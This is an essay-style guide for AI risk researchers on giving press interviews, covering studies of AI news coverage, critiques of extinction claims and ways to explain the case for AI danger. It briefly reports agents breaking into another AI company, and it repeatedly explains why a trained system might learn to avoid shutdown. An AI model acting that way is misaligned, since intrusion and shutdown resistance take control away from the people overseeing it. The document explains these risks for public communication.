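In *Science and the News*, Van Valkenburgh, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on science journalism for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. They report that general-assignment reporters write about half of all science stories, but the estimate dates from 2010, before most newsrooms had anyone covering AI, so it is only a rough guide. They also cite a study in which a third of health stories relied wholly or largely on press releases, and a 2018 survey in which only 34% of outlets employed fact-checkers for their science coverage, so a researcher who misspeaks can't count on the outlet to catch the error.

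According to the review, round-the-clock news favours short pieces about concrete events over pieces about complicated issues. The argument about AI is a complicated issue, so a generalist will tend to call when something has happened, such as a resignation or an open letter, and will have only a few paragraphs for the reasons behind it. On that sort of deadline, a researcher who answers the same day is more useful to the reporter than a better one who replies two days later.

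Generalists also need people to write about. The review recommends personal stories because they can hold readers' attention, and a member of the non-specialist focus group wanted room for ordinary citizens whom science might have helped. A medical reporter can interview a patient, but no one has yet been through a loss of control to AI on the scale researchers worry about. The reporter may instead ask the researcher on the phone whether they sleep at night, or whether they would still have children. Researchers may find these questions beside the point, but the reporter needs the answers. An answer can also explain part of the argument. For example, "What bothers me is that we train these systems and can't look up what they've learned to aim for" expresses the speaker's fears and describes how engineers make AI.

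The review warns that relatively little research has examined what different kinds of science story achieve. Much of the research it cites is about climate change. Its advice on personal stories may not apply to a danger that has no victims to interview.

One advantage generalists have over specialists is that they don't know much more than their audience. They are likely to ask the questions the audience would ask, and an answer that satisfies them is a first sign that it will satisfy the audience. Specialists, like researchers, can forget what their readers don't know, and may not mention that engineers train these systems.

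### Whom reporters quote

Reporters learn much of what they know about AI from the people they call, and several studies have tallied these sources. The best-known study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (December 2019), is now mainly of historical interest. Scott Brennen and three colleagues at Oxford used Google Scholar profiles to list the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They searched for these names in 34 British and 80 American news outlets, in coverage from September 1980 to September 2019, and interviewed some British technology journalists and AI researchers.

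| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with industry ties, out of 150 | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of mentions going to the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70% |
| Scholars with no news mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |

The researchers found no statistical relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them. Industry ties were the strongest predictor of news mentions. In the researchers' model, scholars with these ties received 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. They also look too high next to the raw shares. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its size still gives industry-affiliated scholars about 8 times as many mentions each in Britain and about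 11 times as many in the United States.

Company press offices probably explain some of this, but companies also hired academics who were already famous, so fame may have led to the industry ties. The sample covers only the most prominent scholars who had both a Google Scholar profile and a university email address.

The interviews are more useful today than the percentages because the pressures journalists described in them persist. One journalist said that when you find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, you stick with them, perhaps for too long. Others admitted to taking quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles. A researcher who gives one clear interview may therefore hear from ten more reporters. The same sentence may also appear in articles by several reporters who never called, which is a reason to word it carefully in the first interview.

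Later counts differ on how far industry dominates. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked only at *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and it usually presented academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they had said.

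Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, had coders record who was speaking each time a newspaper article offered an interpretation of AI. The sample was 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business figures 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Among the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, business figures supplied about 36% and scientists about 31%, so the researchers rejected their hypothesis that business would lead by a clear margin.

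The two results conflict less than they seem to. Barakat counted people quoted in a newspaper that covers technology companies closely, after ChatGPT had made those companies front-page news. Zai and colleagues counted interpretations in both tabloids and broadsheets, mostly before that. Zai and colleagues also could not separate scientists with industry ties from the rest, and the Oxford researchers had found that those ties were what mattered. The 62.6% may be the most important number for anyone who gives interviews, because most of the explaining in an article is in the reporter's own words. A researcher who gives one good quotation but leaves the reporter confused has therefore mostly failed.

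Who is quoted seems to affect the tone of coverage. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published in three leading American dailies from mid-2021 to mid-2022. They found a more positive tone when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own products, though the coverage was cautious overall. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* similarly found more criticism of AI than the usual complaint about hype would suggest, in leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023.

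Nearly all of this evidence comes from prestigious newspapers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that the *New York Times* is the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies of AI coverage, although most people get their news from free websites. The evidence hardly covers local radio, regional papers and breakfast television, where a researcher is most likely to meet a generalist.

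### An AI desk in October 2026

Brett Neely edits AI coverage at NPR, the American public radio network. His colleague Joel Rose interviewed him in October 2026 for *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*. Neely came to the subject from editing stories about conspiracy theories and disinformation. When he got access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, one of the first things he made was fake security footage of people stuffing a ballot box, because he had feared that somebody would use it for that.

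After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, interest in AI stories rose sharply, and Neely's team returned to explaining the basics. He remembers editing a simple conversation about why people fear for humanity, meant to separate hyperbole from what listeners should worry about. In another piece, Huo Jingnan explained who the outside evaluators of AI models are. They told her they don't get enough time and that their results poorly predict how a model will behave. Even a desk that has followed AI for years needs sources who can explain elementary points, because its audience is newer to the subject.

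Neely also wants his team to cover what AI is doing to people now. He says "we shouldn't just be talking about" whether someone is building Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. When Rose asks whether the team ever feels like the "doomer desk", he answers that the disruption is already here, while the benefits are still a little theoretical.

He regrets his team's slow start on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company. The team took a few days to see how serious it was, partly because the information came out in pieces and was hard to understand. He says the agents did things they "weren't actually programmed to do". People often talk this way about software, and he may have meant nothing by it. But a listener who took the phrase literally would imagine a list of instructions, so a researcher who hears it from a reporter,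 even an experienced one, should explain training in a sentence.

Neely is only one editor at one broadcaster, but his account suggests that people on the AI beat may still need things explained and don't all use the technology heavily. He says he probably uses it less than listeners would expect.

### Why informed reporters distrust extinction claims

Expertise changes the gap between researcher and reporter but doesn't close it. A general reporter may not know what a trained system is. An AI reporter may know this well and follow all five steps, but still suspect that talk of extinction serves somebody's interests.

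That suspicion partly comes from being good at the job. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* advises reporters to ask companies where their data came from, whether people consented to its use, and how the company treats its workers. Princeton CITP's *CITP Researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* recounts a complaint from Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher interviewed for the CJR article, that reporters repeat whatever a model's producer tells them. A reporter who has absorbed these lessons will stay suspicious when a chief executive announces that his product might end the world.

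Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of existential risk is a company tactic. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and he argues that AI companies instead draw attention to harms that haven't happened yet. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. Politicians at the time were dealing with discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

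A researcher should concede much of this. Someone who says their product could destroy civilisation is also saying that it is very powerful, and perhaps that only its makers can handle it. Neely sees the same contradiction when people at the companies, from the chief executives down, describe a scary technology that needs regulation and then release new versions almost weekly.

But this explains why executives repeat the argument, not where it came from. Yudkowsky was role-playing a confined AI in 2002, and Alexander wrote his FAQ in 2016, years before ChatGPT. Some of the people who press the argument hardest want governments to stop the companies, so they are unlikely to be trying to promote them. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 offers another explanation for the timing, since it alarmed many people who had nothing to sell. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks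 executives more likely noticed how well the story worked.

A claim that serves a company's interests can still be true. The cigarette executives' motives were a good reason to distrust them, but showing that they were wrong took evidence about smoking. A reporter who suspects hype can check whether a company supports rules that would cost it money, and a researcher who suggests this will sound less like the company's spokesman.

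Other critics blame a movement for the warnings. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traces them to two overlapping communities. Rationalists gather around websites such as LessWrong and try to improve human reasoning, and effective altruists try to direct charity to where it does the most good. The article names three rich backers, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and urges reporters to ask who is giving each warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds it.

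Those are fair questions, and researchers do better to answer them before a reporter has to dig. NPR set an example in the interview with Neely, where Rose told listeners that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports the coverage they were discussing. A reporter who knows the funder knows where to look for bias, but not which step of the argument is wrong. The Freethink writer calls the disaster scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying a specific flaw.

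The two accusations also conflict, because in Kayser-Bril's version companies talk about extinction to protect their business, while in the other activists talk about it to shut that business down. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has claimed that its ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Still, someone who says "it's all hype" could mean either accusation, so it is worth asking which. A university researcher with no company funding can answer the first in a sentence, but may still have to explain a grant from Tallinn to answer the second.

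The same article advises reporters not to write that AI "wants" things. Researchers who habitually say that a system would want to survive can lose a careful reporter by using a word their argument doesn't need. They need only say that a shutdown would leave the system's task unfinished.

The complaint that extinction distracts from present harms is harder to answer. Karen Hao, who has covered AI for the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic*, gives the usual reply in the Freethink article. She says that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which will get worse if nobody deals with them. Some cases show the connection. Amazon's researchers, for example, built a program to filter job applications, trained it on the résumés of past hires, who were mostly men, and scrapped it in 2017 after discovering that it discriminated against women. A reporter who knows the story already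 has a small, real example of training that produced something its makers didn't intend. The example doesn't help with the later steps of the argument, though, because the program couldn't resist and Amazon simply got rid of it.

Even a reporter who accepts the connection has limited time and space, so covering extinction leaves less of both for deepfakes. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that social and economic effects were the most common topics when the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* discussed the impact of generative AI, so extinction has hardly displaced everything else in those papers. The finding can't show what they would have covered otherwise. Dividing the space is up to editors, and a researcher who tells a reporter that discrimination is a minor problem will confirm the suspicion that the whole subject of extinction is a diversion.

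### A guide by type of reporter

The table below contains guesses based on what each job rewards, and no study has tested them. Before using a row, it helps to read the reporter's last few pieces on AI and check whether they quote anyone outside the companies, whether they describe AI systems as programmed or trained, and what they have written about extinction. For example, Neely's team at NPR covers "power and influence" and he came from the disinformation beat, so preparing for a typical broadcaster would have been poor preparation for talking to him.

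| Reporter | Likely to ask | Likely to know | Likely to need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Is this marketing? If they believe it, why do they keep building? | The companies, their investors and their rivals | How competition can push a company to build something it fears; that engineers can't look up a trained system's goals |
| Political | What should the government do, and who opposes it? | Bills, lobbying and party positions | The claim about danger on its own, before any policy; what existing law would miss |
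| Technology or AI | What is the evidence? Who funds you? Why not talk about harms happening now? | How companies train models; which promises and warnings are old | A plain statement of interests, then the particular step they doubt |
| Science | Where is the paper, and what do other experts think of it? | Uncertainty, peer review, AI as a research tool | Which AI systems the argument covers; which steps rest on experiments and which on reasoning |
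| Broadcast | Should people be frightened? Why not switch it off? | What the audience will ask; knowledge of AI varies widely | One step in everyday words, usually why a system with no wish to live might still avoid a shutdown |

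## Preparing for what the article will leave out

An hour-long interview runs to about 9,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. If the researcher does two-thirds of the talking and the article quotes two 25-word sentences, readers see about one in 120 of the researcher's words. Some of the rest still helps, because a reporter who has understood the argument will paraphrase it better. But an editor may shorten the paraphrase, and a headline writer who heard none of the conversation may then reduce the whole article to ten words.

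Reasons are easier to cut than conclusions. If a source says, "A capable AI system could resist a shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off," an editor can remove everything after the first comma. What remains is grammatical, faithful to the source and more alarming, but readers no longer learn why a machine would resist.

### The 22-word statement

In May 2023 leading figures in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a 22-word statement that left out the detail a journalist might have cut. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the signatories kept it short because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how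 to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that they hadn't wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message".

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence, objected that the statement never said how extinction could happen. Hendrycks's reason doesn't answer him, since explaining the cause would not have meant proposing another intervention. The disagreement among the signatories explains the omission better. Including any causal step would probably have lost the signatures of people who doubted it, and the names were much of the news. The comparisons also make the omission harder to notice. Readers already know how a virus or a warhead kills people, so a warning about either can leave that out, but most don't know how AI could.

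Without a mechanism to discuss, people discussed the signatories' motives and The Terminator. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices. Mike Laws, who interviewed Mecklin for CJR, asked him about AI as a threat in its own right and apologised for having Skynet in mind. Mecklin then used Skynet to explain what a dangerous superintelligence would be. A researcher on the phone has even less reason to copy the statement's format, because a single quotation doesn't come with a list of famous names.

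### What readers get

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Three researchers at Swedish universities collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian, and extracted 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A program labelled each sentence with the kinds of situation it describes. A sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images, for example, gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after, and judged what part AI played in each.

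| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related label | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 35% / 31% | 64% / 67.5% |
| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% / 16% | 28% / 30.5% |

The paired figures are the two readers' separate judgements. (According to the study's abstract, coverage rose tenfold, but the study's monthly averages give a little over sixfold.) Unspecified threats roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences. The program's labels show a similar pattern. Labels for a dangerous thing or situation, which can apply even if the sentence doesn't name what is in danger, became 1.87 times as common, while labels that require the sentence to name it became only 1.39 times as common.

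Specific dangers such as AI-assisted fraud also drove the rise in alarm, so reporters didn't simply become vaguer. The researchers analyzed single sentences, so a mention of "AI risks" may count as unspecified even if the next sentence explains it. The 22-word statement can't have caused much of the change because it came out in the last days of the period.

Later work sorts the coverage by subject. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, summarise every harm in each article. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 of the articles and sorted them into seven categories. On a sample of 300 that people had also sorted, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1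 is a perfect match.

Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1% covered malicious use. Another 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category includes loss of control but also complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily, so the share of articles about losing control is presumably much lower. Within the category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products and right-leaning ones about mass harm or extinction, though the right-leaning group was small, at roughly 460 articles. Reporters may therefore understand "AI safety" differently depending on which kind of outlet they work for.

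In one example from a right-leaning outlet, AI annihilates humankind "in some sort of existential catastrophe", with no explanation of how. The wording may be GPT-4o's, since the researchers worked from its summaries, but the summary would probably have included a cause if the article had made one prominent.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covered 42,853 articles across 27 countries. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks, so an article that explains the argument may be the only explanation its readers see for months.

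None of these researchers compared an article with the interviews behind it, so we can't tell from their counts whether reporters cut the reasons or never heard them. AI researchers who often use the term "AI risk" are probably responsible for some of the vagueness.

### Before the call

In November 2025 a journalist who had covered AI for over a year published *How to Talk to Journalists* on LessWrong under the pseudonym utilistrutil, so readers can't check the author's record. But much of the practical advice matches that of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement and is far more nervous about the press.

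The guide starts with why the researcher and the reporter are talking. The researcher may want coverage or want to leak something, the reporter may want an expert or suspect that the researcher has inside information, or the two may have met at a party. An outside expert explaining the argument about AI should nearly always speak on the record. An employee of an AI company needs to be more careful, because a reporter who calls about misalignment may also have heard that the company delayed a model. The guide warns that reporters sometimes bluff by asking why something happened when they are trying to confirm that it did. It is best to decide beforehand which subjects are off limits and to openly refuse to discuss them if they come up, since evasion invites the same question in another form.

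The next step is to read the reporter's recent work, which gives clues to what they know and shows whether they break news or comment on it. Reporters who break news tend to be nosier but better at handling sensitive information.

The next step is to ask about the angle. Reporters rarely have a full list of questions in advance, but they can usually name the topics. The guide also suggests asking who else they are talking to, what they have heard so far and when the piece will come out. For this subject, asking what they have heard is probably the best of the four questions, because the answer may show before the interview which steps of the argument the reporter is missing.

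CEA advises against giving interviews on the spot, but also says to reply quickly. A researcher can follow both pieces of advice by answering the phone, asking these questions and offering to call back in half an hour.

### On the record, on background, off the record

Everything a source tells a reporter is on the record unless the reporter agreed otherwise beforehand. If a source says something and then adds "that's off the record", the reporter may refuse.

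| Term | What the reporter may publish | How the article identifies the source |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Anything said, as a quotation or a paraphrase | By name |
| On background | The information, quoted or paraphrased as agreed | By an agreed description, such as "a researcher at the company" |
| Deep background | The information | Not at all, not even by organisation |
| Off the record | Nothing from the conversation, though the reporter may confirm the facts elsewhere and publish them | Not at all |

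These are the usual meanings, but CEA warns that "off the record" varies between journalists and between countries. Some reporters set out their own terms, as Bye does on her website, *AI Journalist*. The guide recommends avoiding the jargon and agreeing in plain words on to whom the article will attribute the information and whether it will quote or paraphrase. A source might ask to be described as "an AI researcher at a British university" and paraphrased. A more precise description is more credible to readers but protects the source less, and "a member of the safety team" provides little anonymity if the team has four people.

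Reporters keep these agreements to protect their professional reputations, since the law generally doesn't enforce them. The agreements cover only what the reporter publishes, so a source who wants the conversation itself kept private has to ask for that separately. Under an embargo, the reporter agrees to hold the story until a set date and time.

The guide and CEA disagree about changing terms partway through an interview. The guide says a source can change them as often as they like, as long as the reporter agrees each time, and can ask afterwards to take back something said by mistake. CEA passes on advisers' warnings that switching confuses both sides, and tells people to assume that the reporter may quote anything they say before, during or after the interview. CEA's rule is safer for a first interview because the source doesn't have to keep track of which terms apply to each sentence.

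Many sources worry about the wrong things. The guide's author recalls people asking to go off the record and then saying something no editor would have printed, such as that a university's approach to robotics software was less promising than it once was.

The guide calls background "your friend", because it keeps the source's name off a clumsy remark. That makes more sense for an employee describing what happened inside a company than for someone explaining a public argument, because readers can't look up an anonymous expert's qualifications or funding. Deep background is good here only for teaching. A researcher can explain to a new reporter how engineers train a model, and the reporter can use the explanation without attributing it to anybody.

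### One to three key points

The guide and CEA both recommend choosing one to three points that must reach the audience. Suppose a researcher makes seven equally interesting points and the article has room for two. Each point has a 29% chance of getting in, and the chance that the two most important ones both get in is about 5%. If the researcher makes only three points, those chances rise to 67% and 33%, and if the researcher makes only two, both get in.

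Reporters choose what is vivid, so they will use an aside about a colleague who has stopped saving for retirement over a careful remark about training. A researcher who doesn't want to see the aside in print should leave it out of the interview.

A researcher can't fit all five steps of the argument into three key points, and has to trust the reporter to paraphrase the rest. The most useful point is usually the step that this reporter's audience doesn't know, such as how engineers make AI systems or why a shutdown would matter to an AI system.

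It is safer to say what the danger is than to deny a misconception, because the article may repeat the misconception. One commenter on CEA's post advises against saying that people sometimes think effective altruism is a cult but it isn't, after seeing that idea in the subheading of an otherwise favourable article. Similarly, saying "This isn't *The Terminator*" about AI gives the journalist a quotation that mentions the film.

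An article can also leave out qualifications. One commenter on Nathan Young's post *advice for journalists* considers never speaking to reporters about anything uncertain, expecting them to make any guess sound certain. A researcher who followed that rule could say almost nothing about advanced AI. Researchers can instead put the uncertainty in the verb, as in "may learn" or "could resist", because an editor can delete a separate sentence about uncertainty more easily than a word in the middle of the claim.

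### Cutting 120 words to 25

Suppose a reporter asks why people couldn't turn a dangerous system off, and a researcher gives this answer, which is 120 words long:

> People often ask why we couldn't just switch an AI system off. Today we usually can. But companies train these systems to finish long jobs without help, and the systems get better at working around obstacles. A shutdown is an obstacle, because a system that is off can't finish its job. So a capable enough system could learn to avoid shutdowns, even though nobody asked it to and it has no fear of death. We can't rule that out by reading the code, because engineers train these systems rather than write them line by line. I think a system that avoids shutdowns could be a serious danger to humanity.

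It is a reasonable answer for a patient listener. The reporter has room for 25 words and takes the most striking parts:

> A capable enough system could learn to avoid being shut down, even though nobody asked it to. I think that could be a serious danger to humanity.

The researcher said all of this and has no grounds for complaint, but the article has cut the explanation of why a machine would avoid being shut down. A reader who wonders why will probably assume that the machine became conscious and wanted to live, which the researcher had taken care to deny.

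The fault is partly in how the researcher built the answer. The reason is in the fifth sentence and the conclusion is in the sixth, so the reporter could take one and leave the other. The closing sentence about humanity makes sense anywhere, and it sounds like a quotation. A researcher who had prepared could have offered these 25 words instead:

> We train these systems to finish jobs, and a system that's switched off can't finish anything, so a capable system may learn to prevent its own shutdown.

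The causal step is "a system that's switched off can't finish anything", and "so" connects it to the conclusion. Because of the word "one", "a capable one may learn to prevent shutdowns" makes no sense by itself, so an editor who wants the ending has to keep the beginning or rewrite the sentence. The sentence also mentions training, includes the word "may", and doesn't describe the machine as wanting to survive.

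The sentence still leaves out a lot. Readers don't learn that people can usually switch off today's systems, that nobody can read a system's aims in its code, or that the researcher thinks humanity could be in danger. The reporter can paraphrase those points, and will probably ask about the danger to humanity. An honest researcher has to answer, but can include the reason in the answer ("and if it's much more capable than we are, we might not get control back"). The sentence is also duller than the cut version, so some reporters won't use it. The method is a rule of thumb, and I know of no experiment on whether editors keep such sentences.

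After the interview, the researcher can email the reporter this sentence, links to any papers mentioned, and anything that came to mind later. The guide recommends catching misunderstandings early, since reporters and editors hate making corrections after publication. The researcher can ask to see their quotations beforehand, but some publications forbid reporters to share them. They can always ask when the article will come out and send feedback once it has.

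### Whether to talk at all

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to talk to journalists. Young, who is wary, says in a passage quoted in *How to Talk to Journalists* that he deals with reporters "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers", and he sets terms to stop them spreading what he says without permission. The guide accepts most of his complaints but still favours talking to reporters on balance.

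One participant in the discussion of Young's post refuses to give quotes to reporters who won't take responsibility for their headlines, and suspects that reporters understate how much influence they have over headlines. A commenter on CEA's post heard the opposite in media training, that the sub-editor chooses the headline and rarely gives way even when the reporter wants a balanced article. Practice probably differs between newsrooms. It is easy to ask reporters to take responsibility for the headline, but a researcher who insists on it will lose some good reporters who have no say.

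Young's critics also pointed out that reporters have duties to readers as well as to sources. One objected that his standards would have prevented the journalist Kelsey Piper from publishing her conversation with Sam Bankman-Fried. *Journalists and the people they interview* (2026) says that the reporter usually gets material and the source gets to tell a story, but adds that journalism is a public trust. A source can negotiate attribution but shouldn't expect the reporter to handle their publicity.

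CEA is less hostile to reporters and says they are generally trying to do an important job, but it worries that sources are unprepared. It calls an interview very risky without training and practice, and compares it to giving a talk to thousands or millions of people that will stay on file indefinitely. Much of this advice is for people whom reporters ask about effective altruism itself. They may end up speaking for a whole movement, which is harder than a researcher's job of explaining one technical argument.

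Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, does almost the reverse. She talks to reporters as much as possible, listens to their questions and says what she thinks, with hardly more of an agenda than she has in the rest of her life. After perhaps hundreds of conversations, she can think of about two cases where the coverage seemed unfair or unfriendly. The *New Yorker* called her an oversharer and described her chaotic preparations for a dinner party, which she thought was accurate.

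If "hundreds" means 200, two bad cases are 1%. But Grace is a lenient judge, and she suspects that other people would see some of what she considers imperfect summary as lies. She also wonders whether reporters treat her well because she is friendly to them, or whether she just minds the risk less. She doesn't know why her policy works, so she stops short of recommending it. Practice may explain part of it. Answering the same questions a hundred times is a form of rehearsal, so her success is weak evidence of how an unprepared beginner would do.

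The guide's companion piece, *Why Talk to Journalists*, argues that researchers who refuse to talk leave the subject to the least scrupulous sources, including company press officers. It says that misquotation is rarer than people in AI safety expect, and that they have generalised too much from one dispute with Cade Metz of the *New York Times*. It adds that even a misquoted source may have improved the article overall. That is plausible, but a misquotation harms the source, while the benefit goes to everyone else. The author is also a journalist, and journalists need sources. The piece lists motives for talking, such as gaining status and steering the debate. One reader found the list cynical, and the author conceded that some sources simply want to help.

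The author cites a CNN report about a suicide involving ChatGPT to show how much one quotation can do. In the report, a former OpenAI employee said of the companies, "I think they're all rushing as fast as they can to get stuff out." The author thinks this connected the death to the larger safety problem. The quotation does bring in competition between companies, but it doesn't mention losing control of AI or explain how haste could lead to that. A newcomer will therefore learn only that the companies are in a hurry, though a reader who already knows the argument will make the connection.

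Public health experts have faced the same choice. The preface to Tofel's *Engaging with the Press* (2024), a Harvard primer written for them, says that many find the press daunting but that communicating through it is imperative.

The case for giving an interview depends heavily on who the reporter would interview instead. If it would be a colleague who explains the argument equally well, declining does almost no harm. If the article will otherwise quote only chief executives and their critics, even a clumsy interview may improve it, because the reporter will at least have heard the argument. CEA suggests finding out whether the piece will go ahead without you, which the reporter can usually say. A university researcher who knows no company secrets risks little more than an embarrassing quotation, and half an hour of preparation reduces that risk. An employee who knows about an unreleased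 model could lose their job over one careless answer, and would do better to follow CEA's advice than Grace's example.

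## Explaining the argument during an interview

A researcher may have prepared a good sentence about shutdowns, only to find that the reporter asks about something else or has never heard that engineers train AI systems. The researcher then has to work out which step is missing while talking. This order works for most questions:

1. Answer the question the reporter asked, in one sentence if possible.
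2. Find out what the reporter already accepts that bears on it.
3. Add one missing step.
4. Give one example of that step.
5. Ask for a teach-back, in which the reporter restates the step in their own words.
6. Go on only if the restatement is right. Otherwise, explain the same step another way.

It helps to answer a reporter's question before giving background, because a reporter who gets ten minutes of background instead will suspect the researcher of avoiding the question. If the reporter asks whether an AI can be switched off, the researcher can answer "Usually, yes, with today's systems," even if the reporter can't yet see why anyone is worried.

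A quick way to find out what reporters already believe about AI is to ask what they would compare it to. People's metaphors can reveal views they would struggle to state outright, according to *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of how the public describes AI. A reporter who says "autocomplete" probably pictures something that only produces text, and needs to hear that companies now sell systems that carry out tasks. One who says "a keen intern" already accepts that AI can carry out a task and misunderstand it.

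*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the closest thing to a field trial, though it involved politicians rather than journalists. It describes briefings that García Martínez gave to British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI. Most of them knew little about AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She follows Yudkowsky's advice to start from what the listener accepts, and when someone says a vague "that won't happen", she asks why. One politician turned out to believe that a company's board would stop any dangerous project because that is the board's job.

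She suggests replying, "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?" A journalist would recognise that as a leading question, since nobody thinks boards are perfect. Admitting that they're imperfect also doesn't show that a board would fail here. Asking what the board would need to know, and who would tell it, would reveal more.

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met publicly supported the campaign, which acknowledged a risk of extinction. That is impressive, but they had all agreed to a meeting, and nobody briefed a similar group differently for comparison. Support is also a poor measure of understanding. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, written after she had doubled the number of meetings, she still sent new readers to the first post for the core insights.

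She also found that examples can distract from the argument. When she compared AI with bridges, medicines or aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before anyone uses them, the conversation sometimes turned to bridges instead. A second example adds another possible distraction, so it is better to save it in case the first one fails.

### Asking for the argument back

In *Making the Most of Media Interviews*, Zimmer describes how Rafaël Najmanovich, a computational biologist, explained his work on a coronavirus variant to several local reporters and found many of their articles oversimplified and unclear. He now plans to ask reporters to explain his work back to him, "almost as if I was in a classroom".

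Asking a reporter to explain the argument back can feel like a classroom test, which a fellow professional may resent. The researcher can avoid this by blaming the explanation: "I often explain this badly. How would you put it to your readers?" The researcher then also hears a draft of the paraphrase that may appear in the article. Saying "yes, exactly" confirms that the paraphrase is fair, so the researcher should say it only about a sentence they would be happy to see attributed to them.

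The American Geophysical Union's *A Scientist's Guide to Working with the Media* recommends either asking the journalist "Did that make sense?" or asking them to restate the point. Asking for a restatement is far more useful, because a journalist who has replaced an unfamiliar idea with a familiar one, such as a machine that fears death, will sincerely answer yes to the first question.

Checking each step can make a large difference. The listener in the earlier example has an 80% chance of grasping each of the five steps, and about a 33% chance of following them all. If the teach-back reveals every failure and a second explanation also works 80% of the time, the chance per step rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%, and the chance of following all five to about 82%. In practice, some failures will go unnoticed, and a listener who missed a step once may be more likely to miss it again. A short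 interview has time for only one or two checks, which are best used on the step that the reporter's question depends on.

### Words that mislead

Some of the field's technical terms are also ordinary words, so a reporter may misunderstand them without noticing. AGU gives "model" as an example.

| Term | What a newcomer may hear | Plain substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Book learning | Skill at planning and solving problems, including problems with people |
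| Goal | A desire, so the machine must be conscious | What the system keeps working towards |
| Alignment | Taking a political side | Whether the system does what its makers and users intended |
| Superintelligence | A chatbot that knows everything | AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, including planning and persuasion |
| Model | A small copy of something | The trained system |

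A definition of intelligence such as "the ability to get what you want" would assume what the researcher has to show.

The word "goal" probably causes the most confusion. García Martínez found that some people assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A satnav is a useful counterexample because it finds another route to the destination after a missed turn, though nobody thinks it wants to arrive.

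Researchers needn't worry much if they slip and say that a system "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading, including whether people might lose the ability to turn it off. Across both kinds of system, the evidence favoured the wording having little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures. For language models alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive.

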